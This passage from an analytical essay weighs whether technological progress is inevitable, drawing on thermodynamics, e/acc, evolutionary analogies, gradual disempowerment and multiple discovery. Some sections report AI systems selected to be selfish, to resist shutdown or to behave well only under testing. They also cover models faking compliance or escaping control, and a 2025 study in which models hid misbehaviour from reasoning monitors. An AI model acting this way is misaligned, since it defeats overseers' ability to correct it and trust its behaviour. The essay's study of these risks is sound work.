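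Other physicists accept much of this reasoning but disagree about its biological meaning. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's relation in a different way and thought it rested on credible physical principles. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, rejects the common reading that heat release sets a universal limit on how fast organisms multiply and die, because bacteria that die do not turn back into the food they came from. With the observed death rate of *E. coli*, the formula requires each division to dissipate at least 7.6 kT of energy, less than a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. England's estimate of the actual amount is more than 40 billion times larger, so the limit barely constrains real bacteria.

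Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, went beyond replication to consider any matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. Suppose the matter starts in state A and could end in state B or state C. Their approximate formula for how much likelier B is than C can be written as

ln[P(A→B)/P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln P_rev + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

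Each Δ means the value for B minus the value for C. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements belong to the final state. P_rev is the probability of returning to A, which is higher when the barriers between the states are low. Ψ is the average heat released during the transition, and Φ corrects for fluctuations in that heat. If the other terms are equal, the matter is more likely to end up in the state whose formation released more heat.

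Some arrangements of matter absorb energy from an outside force better than others, just as a swing goes higher when someone pushes it in time with its own rhythm. Matter can therefore come to look adapted to its surroundings without reproducing, an idea known as dissipative adaptation. But average heat is only one of the terms that affect how likely an outcome is, and any of the others can outweigh it. Perunov and colleagues state that maximising average heat alone need not give a likely outcome. A process that absorbs work may be more likely than its reversal but no more likely than a different process from the same starting point. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial".

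### What effective accelerationism added

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. Two of its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), argue for it from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Citing England, they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, intelligence as a faster version of it, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources towards the growth of civilisation. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards what they call the technocapital singularity.

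England's formula compares two possible outcomes and contains several terms that may have opposing effects. The phrase "exponentially favors" reflects only the term for average heat. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also don't derive the steps from heat to intelligence and from intelligence to capitalism.

The founding text of e/acc argues against controlling technology on the grounds that regulators cannot observe or model a chaotic economy well enough to steer it, and that central control reduces the variety a society needs in order to adapt. These arguments might be right, but they are about information and don't depend on thermodynamics. The text also complains that over-regulation "slows down progress", which concedes that governments can slow technology, so it doesn't support the claim that technology cannot be slowed.

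### What a tendency to release heat leaves open

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but argues that e/acc applies it too widely. The formula assumes an outside source of work. The Sun provides one for the Earth, but there is no known source for the universe as a whole.

Even on a planet with a suitable energy source, releasing heat does not require life. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total amount of sunlight. It turns that sunlight into heat without any living things. A patch of soil also converts about as much sunlight into heat without a tree as with one. (Plants do change how much light the ground reflects, so the totals are not identical.)

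The same problem arises with computers. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, whether the chip is training an AI model or multiplying random numbers. A one-gigawatt electric heater releases as much heat as a one-gigawatt data centre. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and the Earth absorbs about two million times as much power from the Sun. A tendency to release more heat would therefore hardly distinguish a planet with AI from one without it.

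If the goal is to maximise entropy, throwing matter into a black hole would usually achieve more than building a civilisation with it, because black holes contain far more entropy than all the stars and gas in the universe. Defenders of the maximum power principle can avoid this conclusion by arguing, as Hall and McWhirter do, that selection favours organisms that gain useful energy for survival and reproduction, and that entropy is only a by-product. This explains life better, but it relies on competition between organisms rather than on the second law. It applies to technology only if machines compete in a similar way.

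The second law is compatible with many outcomes, including lifeless planets, planets where life never gets beyond bacteria, and civilisations that decide to stop at a certain level of technology. A statistical tendency also sets no date, since a state that is very likely in the long run may still take longer to appear than the universe has existed. England's formula does not make 2030 more likely than 2300, or language models more likely than better solar panels. Calculating its terms for human society would require such detailed knowledge of how that society works that the formula would add little.

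Even if physics favoured more intelligence, that would not show that people ought to help it along. A reader commenting on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. People can accept the physics and still resist natural tendencies, as they do when they treat an infection or refrigerate food.

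### The argument from long trends

Defenders' best reply relies on history. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson compares things by their energy rate density, which *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* defines as the energy an object transforms per unit of time and mass. The Sun is so massive that it releases only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting person releases about 1.4. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* describes how this measure places stars, organisms and machines on a single rising scale.

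Hall and McWhirter also cite three new forms of photosynthesis, followed by fire, farming and industry, each of which increased the energy available to life or to human societies. They reproduce a list of machines from a man pushing a lever in 3000 BC (0.05 horsepower) to a nuclear power plant in 1970 (1.52 million horsepower). Defenders can fairly argue that so many separate increases are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that critics need to explain them.

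Part of the explanation is a selection effect. Complexity must increase enough to produce intelligent life before anyone can ask why it increased. Even if life stalled on almost every planet, the few with intelligent life would all have a history of increasing complexity. Earth's past therefore provides little evidence about how often such increases happen.

The choice of data points also matters, because the list picks out some of the most powerful machines of each era, and a series of records can only go up. A sequence of a hundred random numbers with no trend will contain about five records on average, counting the first. Machines have improved far too much for chance to explain it, but a list of records still leaves out declines and can miss a plateau if it stops early. This list ends in the 1970s. The power of its machines rose 190-fold between 1900 and 1970, while today's largest single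 reactors produce only about 50% more than the 1970 entry.

Energy rate density is also a poor guide to intelligence, because it ranks a bacterium far above a human brain. By England's figures, a fast-growing *E. coli* releases about 4,000 watts per kilogram of dry mass. A human brain uses about 20 watts and is roughly three-quarters water, so it uses about 60 watts per kilogram of dry mass.

These corrections do not eliminate the trend. The most powerful machines today are far more powerful than those of three centuries ago, and the most complex organisms are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. But *The Entropy of Entropy* reports that researchers still disagree about whether nature has any overall direction. The growth of machines has a more ordinary explanation, which is that engineers built on earlier designs and had large unused stores of coal and oil. This fits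 Lotka's original principle, which predicts growth only while untapped energy remains and within whatever constraints apply.

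## The analogy with biological evolution

Many writers think that the natural selection behind Lotka's principle acts on machines too. Selection doesn't require cells or genes, and customers who keep choosing one product over another may have much the same effect as a drought that kills one kind of finch and spares another. If so, technology could move towards a Singularity without anyone wanting it to. But buyers and lawmakers, unlike a drought, can change what they select for.

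### What selection requires

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Individuals must differ from one another, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must survive and reproduce more than others. Where all three conditions hold, the more successful variants become more common. The conditions also fit many things that are not alive:

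| Condition | Technologies | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Designs differ in price, speed and safety | Firms use different methods | Models differ in abilities, goals and limits |
| Inheritance | New designs keep most features of older ones | Staff pass on routines, and rivals copy them | Developers adapt old models and reuse data and code |
| Differences in success | Buyers prefer some designs | Some firms earn more and expand | Some models gain more users and imitators |

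*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives web browsers as an example. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer by preventing users from removing it, and some websites worked only with it. People abandoned it anyway as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google Chrome. Microsoft wanted Internet Explorer to last, but users' choices had more influence on the outcome.

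Meeting the conditions for selection does not determine how strong selection is or where it leads. Hat fashions, for example, also meet these conditions but change in no particular direction.

### Basalla and Kelly

The historian George Basalla developed the analogy at length in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that every new artefact descends from earlier ones, even those popularly credited to a lone genius. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, drew on older Indian machines, and barbed wire imitated thorny hedges. Inventors produce far more novelties than a society can use, and economic, military and cultural pressures determine which survive.

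Basalla did not think this process had a goal. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but did not build carts, which would have been of little use without draught animals. In the Middle East, camels displaced wheeled vehicles for centuries because they carried goods more cheaply and did not need roads. Whether selection favours the wheel therefore depends on local conditions.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the connected system of tools, institutions and ideas the "technium", treats it as a continuation of biological evolution, and argues that it has directions of its own. He thinks people can shape the details of a technology but that a ban usually only postpones it, which is close to the claim that technology can't be stopped. Variation and selection alone would not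 establish that technology has a direction, and Kelly's belief in one rests largely on convergence, the tendency of separate lineages or societies to arrive at similar solutions.

### Hendrycks on AI

Hendrycks predicts that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish, and illustrates this with an invented story. A company's staff at first check everything its AI produces. After months without finding anything to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Some companies also replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". A system under the weaker rule has more options, so it tends to outperform the others and spread. Because companies that hold back lose business to those that don't, managers could take each of these steps even if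 they all disliked where the steps led.

Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it helps the AI spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. He says the word often applies to an AI that takes over someone's job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies it to AIs that help people build cleverer but less interpretable successors. An AI could do either without any drive for power, so Hendrycks needs a further argument to show that an AI that is selfish in this sense would resist being switched off. He suggests that people will tend to remove systems that are easy to deactivate and keep those that have become entangled in daily operations.

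His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up control for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. This is good evidence that competition favours capable systems over transparent ones, but weaker evidence about whether those systems become selfish.

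Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, only the intensity of selection remains in question. That intensity matters a great deal, because weak selection can lose out to regulation, habit or a designer's preferences. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful, and asked for a formal model instead of a series of verbal arguments.

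### How a rule can reverse selection

A very simple model already shows how much depends on intensity. Suppose that those who adopt a technology outgrow those who do not by a factor of 1 + s in each round, where a round might be a financial year or a product cycle. The odds, meaning the number of adopters divided by the number of non-adopters, then grow by the same factor:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

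If 1% of firms have adopted the technology, the odds are 1/99. At 99% they are 99, which is 9,801 times as high. Going from 1% to 99% therefore takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln(1 + s) rounds, which is about 188 if s is 0.05 and about 50 if it is 0.2. Even a small advantage leads to almost complete adoption if it lasts, and the formula has no term for what anyone wants.

Selection acts on the net payoff, which includes the effect of rules. If a tax, a liability rule or a ban reduces the adopters' relative growth by t, the factor becomes 1 + s − t. If s is 0.05 and t is 0.08, the odds shrink by 3% each round, and a technology that had reached 99% would fall back to 1% in about 302 rounds. If t is only 0.03, the technology still spreads, but the rule delays it considerably, so that going from 1% to 99% takes about 464 rounds instead of 188.

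The calculation assumes that adopters obey the rule. If they can evade it at a cost of 0.02, evaders outgrow non-adopters by 3% a round and spread despite the tax. Hendrycks recalls that Volkswagen installed software that made its cars' emissions look low during official tests, although the cars polluted more on the road. He thinks safety tests could similarly favour AIs that behave well only during testing.

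*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which rules can backfire in this way. In the model, "aligned" AI systems use some of their resources to provide a service to people, while "self-directed" ones use everything for their own replication. Helping humanity in general gives an AI lineage no advantage, because its rivals share the benefit. However, copies of the same AI also share infrastructure and can fail together. If people then restore the helpful systems first, helpfulness insures a lineage against such failures and can spread even though it leaves fewer resources for replication in normal times.

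This works only if people can tell which systems have helped them and the systems need people to recover. Penalties must also be strong enough that the systems don't benefit from self-directed behaviour, but not so strong that the systems gain more by faking compliance or escaping control than by complying. As evidence that strong penalties can lead to faked compliance, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

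In the model, alignment produced by restrictions also erodes after the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real AI populations. Still, they suggest that a temporary rule may provide only temporary safety, and that governments need good inspection as well as high penalties.

### Where technology differs from life

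Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that designers have foresight. Dog breeding and survival in the wild both meet Lewontin's conditions, but Hendrycks bases his prediction that AIs will be selfish on what happens in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. AI developers likewise decide which models to build and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

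The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to show that Darwinian reasoning does not depend on biology, also shows how foresight can matter. It divides the change in a population's average trait, z̄, into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w is the growth of each variant, w̄ is its average, and Δz is how far a new version differs from its predecessor. The first part measures selection and the second measures changes made in passing the trait on. For example, if two AI products have equally many users, and one works for two hours without a human check while the other works for ten, the average is six hours. If the ten-hour product's user base grows by 20% while the other's stays the same, selection raises the average to about 6.4 hours. But if its designers also cut its limit from ten hours to nine, the redesign outweighs selection and the average falls to about 5.8.

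A proponent can reply that designers work for competing firms, and that the firm with the ten-hour product has little reason to cut the limit. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce results that no participant intended. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed lethal machines. Their objection is therefore stronger against the prediction that machines will become selfish than against the prediction that they will become ever more capable. Breeders' control has not prevented useful animals from spreading, since humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Butler's argument about machines depends only on their being useful.

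Animals inherit their features mainly from their parents, whereas engineers can copy any competitor's design. An explainer on the news site Stuff describes how an AI might work out which function it needed to survive, then find and add the code for it. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing across lineages tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". But bacteria exchange genes across lineages and still evolve quickly, so borrowing probably makes useful improvements spread faster. It can also reduce the disadvantage of waiting, because a firm or country that holds back may later be able to copy what others have learned.

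Many traits persist without being the best available. Hendrycks mentions the human appetite for sugar and fat, which is harmful when food is plentiful, and the internet, which its designers built for academics with little thought for security. Decades of patches have not fully fixed the security problems, because so much now depends on the original design. The drive for efficiency can therefore leave a society stuck with an inferior technology.

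Defenders of the analogy reply that selection removes such leftovers once they become enough of a disadvantage. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in a dish and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh one. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, losing everything it did not need for copying. Sotala fears that competition will strip away human nature in the same way. However, Spiegelman had set up the experiment so that only fast copying mattered, and he could have ended it by not preparing another dish.

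Buyers and laws create the conditions in which technologies compete. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely and have still become much safer, because passengers fear crashes and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, and some analysts think its safety rules have significantly held the industry back.

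AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or airlines. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while AI has far more uses and its inner workings are obscure. Much of the harm from an AI system could also fall on people who never bought it, whereas the people who die in an airline's crashes are its customers. Consumer choice would then provide little protection, and governments would have to do more of the selecting.

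### Gradual disempowerment

AI could also weaken people's ability to set these conditions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because both depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, citizens might keep their votes but lose much of their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

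They expect competition to cause this even if AI improves gradually and no system tries to seize power. A firm that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that hands its decisions to AI. The winners can then use their profits to lobby for weaker rules and influence public opinion. In the growth model above, adopters would spend part of their gains on lowering t.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss several ways to raise t, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. They regard these mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that give up AI's economic benefits may become weaker than those that do not. The proposals therefore depend on international coordination. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they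 believe people can still intervene.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites the scenarios as evidence that progress will continue. Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe what would follow if AI replaced human labour, and a shortage of chips, power or investment could still interrupt that. But if they are right that people lose leverage as AI replaces their labour, restrictions will become harder to pass as AI spreads. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can reward AI systems effectively for good behaviour only while those systems depend on them, which is another reason to act early.

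### Removing the competition

Selection needs a population of competitors, which people could reduce or eliminate. In 2023, the AI blogger Beren proposed weakening evolution among AIs by limiting their number, variety and ability to copy themselves. He thought a few dominant companies could afford the extra cost of making AI safe, unlike firms in a fully competitive market, but he doubted that AI would stay so concentrated. Sotala discusses a more extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a "singleton", or world order with a single highest decision-maker that could control evolution, and expects any such attempt to fail. A monopoly would also create a danger of abuse, and might develop AI quickly for its own reasons.

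Biologists have made a related proposal, that people should control how AIs are copied. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry and Friederich think breeders still control today's AI, but they agree that systems that reproduced and competed unsupervised could be a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that natural selection can produce selfish creatures in computers as well as in living matter.

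A binding agreement could remove competitive pressure without putting one company or government in charge. Hendrycks calls for "unprecedented multi-lateral cooperation to extinguish competitive pressures", and cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree to limit risks. He presents selection as what happens if people fail to coordinate, so the best-known evolutionary argument about AI does not support the claim that a Singularity cannot be stopped.

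Those who consider AI unstoppable mainly reply with Vinge's point about national bans, which is that the governments making the rules also compete. If governments with lax rules outgrow those with strict ones by a factor of 1 + s, the same arithmetic applies to governments. Reversing the direction would take a rule that binds them all, or one that imposes a penalty greater than s on those that refuse to join.

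## Whether inventions come in a fixed order

Laws and buyers can redirect technology only where more than one path is open. Some writers think there is usually just one, because each invention becomes possible once certain earlier ones exist, and somebody then makes it. On this view, people would have invented much the same machines in much the same order whoever had been in charge. If that is right, people can choose who builds AI but not what kind of AI gets built.

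### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend this view with few qualifications. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that, whatever anyone chooses now, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", by much the same methods.

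Arguments about whether inventions come in a fixed order start from the "tech tree", the idea that each technology depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. The term comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players must research one technology to unlock the next. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, the designer Sid Meier is said to have put together the tree for *Civilization* after only cursory research.

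Barnett and his co-founders argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. For a recent example, Barnett and his co-founders cite GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

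Their other evidence comes from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids built around plazas, currency, the concept of zero, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

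The essay claims that nobody can forgo a powerful technology for good, and it treats nuclear weapons as a better test of this than human cloning. It concedes that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, so it does not support the claim that nobody can slow AI.

### What a tech tree leaves open

A tech tree fixes the order of two inventions only if one depends on the other. Suppose ten inventions form five pairs, and in each pair one must come before the other. Without those constraints, people could make the ten inventions in 3,628,800 orders. Each constraint halves that number, which still leaves 113,400. Real technologies have many more dependencies, but these leave a single possible order only if every invention requires the one before it.

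In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the Mechanize essay, the entrepreneur Luke Drago makes the same point about weapons. He writes that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that defences against cyberattacks need not come after new ways of attacking. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that works for individual users.

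The claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible is harder to test, because historians rarely list the inventions that people could have made but did not. The wait can be long, and the engineering writer Brian Potter, in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter suspects that such waits are common but does not claim to have shown it.

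GPT-4 arrived quickly partly because of choices that could have gone differently. As Drago points out, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. He can't measure that, but without them the same chips could easily have gone to other uses for some years.

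### How often people make the same discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Kelly (2010) quotes their discussion of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. They asked whether it was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. The psychologist Floyd Allport, reviewing Ogburn's theory in *Social Change* (1924), summarised it as the view that a genius's achievement is the inevitable product of the thought of the age.

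In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which people make the same discovery independently. He also noticed that scholars had been independently identifying this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century (Potter 2025, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*). Merton concluded that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.

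A list of examples shows that multiple discovery happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers passed over. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looks for studies that also count discoveries made only once, starting with a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics. About 63% said another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk was about 2.5% per project. That is compatible with the 63% figure, since a scientist who faced that risk on 40 projects would have a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

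Later data give similar or lower rates. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. Between 1999 and 2017, this overlap occurred for 2.9% of proteins. Patents seem to overlap much less. Until 2013, the American patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and the decisions from these proceedings cover only about 0.02% of patents. That figure excludes any duplicates that nobody contested.

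Clancy also used these rates to estimate that if one researcher abandoned an idea, and the chance of someone else publishing it stayed at 2–3% a year, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody had done so after twenty years. This estimate probably overstates how much discoveries depend on any one researcher. Scientists avoid projects on which rivals are ahead, and hardly anyone tries to discover something already known, so the data leave out many people who could have made the same discovery. The average also mixes obscure ideas with famous ones, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people expect to be important.

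### What chance alone predicts

Multiple discovery can be common even when many possible discoveries go unmade. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed chance models that show why. Suppose that many discoveries are possible in some period, that people make each one λ times on average, and that they work independently. The probability that exactly k people make a particular discovery is then given by the Poisson distribution:

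P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

If λ is 1, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Historians see only the 63% of discoveries that somebody made, and 42% of those are multiples. Historians could therefore compile a long list of multiples even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries.

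| Average number of discoverers (λ) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The top row roughly matches the rate for proteins and, taken literally, would mean that biologists missed 94% of the opportunities open to them in a given period. But λ varies widely between ideas. It may be close to zero for an obscure lemma and well above three for a goal that many rich companies are pursuing at once. Capable AI agents are in the second group, so a single engineer will not prevent them by refusing to work on them.

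The model also supports the view that a missed discovery will usually be made later. If λ stays at 1 per decade, only 5% of opportunities remain after three decades. But λ depends on how many people are trying, what equipment they can get and whether anyone pays them. If a law cut λ from 1 per decade to 0.1, the average wait would rise from ten years to a hundred. When one independent inventor quits, another can take their place, unless the same rule or shortage stops them all.

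### When scientists lose contact

Hall and Héroult did not know of each other's work, but they had learned much the same chemistry. Ione (1999) notes in *Multiple Discovery* that, under this concept, scientists belong to a community whose discoveries grow out of continual exchange. Two discoveries within one community are evidence of what people are likely to do with the same background knowledge, but weaker evidence of what a separate community would have found.

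Wars provide a partial test of whether inventions come in a fixed order. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study that compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before the war, titles from opposing sides were about as similar as titles from within the United States, but they grew steadily less alike until the war ended. As scientists lost access to one another's work, they increasingly studied different things.

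The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer, and their experience suggests that a good idea can go undiscovered for decades in a rich country full of capable people. Andrey Kolmogorov trained several generations of students in Moscow, and they developed some fields in which American mathematicians did far less. In 1990 Persi Diaconis of Harvard described a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had done extensive work on such problems.

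Engineering may diverge less than mathematics, because practical goals and physical constraints narrow the choices. Both sides in the Cold War built jet fighters and satellites, but they were watching each other closely, so this is weak evidence that either side would have built the same machines alone.

### Replaying the tape

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He thought that a small change early on would send evolution down a completely different path. Kelly expects technology to take much the same path despite such changes, but admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result each time.

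Convergent evolution is the main evidence against Gould, since separate lineages serve as partial reruns. The camera eye is an impressive case, but the vertebrate and octopus versions differ. In vertebrates the nerve fibres lie in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while in octopuses they lie behind it. Lists of convergent features have the same weakness as lists of multiple discoveries, because they omit the lineages that did something else. Drago points out, for example, that spiders have eight eyes. Among the millions of species on Earth, only one lineage has developed advanced technology, so there is no example of convergence in the trait that matters most for the Singularity.

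In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy applies Gould's question to technology. He suspects that the major kinds of technology would tend to appear eventually, but thinks policy can have a large influence on their timing, sequence and details. In his account, different histories could diverge because there are far too many ways to combine existing parts for inventors to explore them all, and because options that get an early lead, often by accident, attract more users and research. Other factors could make histories converge: only a few combinations may be useful, people can discover the same law of nature by many routes, and human inventors can look further ahead than evolution can.

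These differences would matter even if the destination were the same. The blogger Keller, a self-described technological determinist, accepts much of what Mechanize says about the power of technology, but points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that plenty of the world's water has not reached the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller also compares Britain's former colonies, which were all going to become independent sooner or later. Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while in India independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and the displacement of millions.

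### Societies that took other paths

The Mechanize essay lists the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations developed. But people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and not on carts. Basalla attributed this to the lack of draught animals. Drago finds this explanation inadequate because people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves. The Aztecs already used slaves to carry goods, and the Maya built raised roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. The Incas had a pack animal, the llama, but loaded cargo on its back.

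Whatever the reason, knowing about the wheel did not determine how people used it. The same is true of movable type, which Chinese printers had centuries before Gutenberg. It had a much greater effect in Europe, partly because printers there needed a few dozen letters instead of thousands of characters.

A determinist can reply that the delays were temporary, since Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago objects that if any delay can count as temporary, no evidence could refute the theory. Wheeled transport also reached Mexico from Europe, so its arrival shows that useful inventions spread, not that every society would eventually invent them. He sees a similar problem in the essay's claim that people cannot refuse technologies with a decisive advantage. Unless the essay specifies in advance which technologies have one, a determinist can dismiss any technology people refuse as insufficiently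 useful.

Maas, the legal scholar who wrote about England's missing sawmills, has collected cases of divergence in a series of essays. The cases include Cahokia, a Native American society that became complex, hierarchical and dominant without writing, and the stick charts that Marshall Islanders used for navigation. He rejects the suggestions that such differences were all frivolous, all obvious dead ends, or all simply the result of local materials and needs.

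*No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026) addresses another objection, that such societies were not truly technological. The title refers to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. If only societies with monuments, roads and standing armies count as civilisations, then it is circular to say that all civilisations converge on them. Judging societies by what survives also favours those that built in stone. In the second century, the Kushan Empire built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall, but they burned down completely.

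A better reason for discounting old cases is that modern economies work differently. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought technical change was less predictable before capitalism because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas replies that inventors were active long before the Industrial Revolution, and that historians still disagree about whether it depended on coal, dense populations, printing or a culture of improvement. So nobody can say with confidence which earlier technologies led to the Industrial Revolution.

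This reply only partly succeeds. A modern company can copy a rival's better method within months, so an inferior technology probably survives less easily now than in Cahokia. Maas agrees that recent history is the better guide. But if premodern societies are too different to count, the parallels between the Aztecs and the Spanish don't count either, and the essay loses its main evidence of convergence between isolated societies.

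### Rival readings of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI's future are largely of this kind. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

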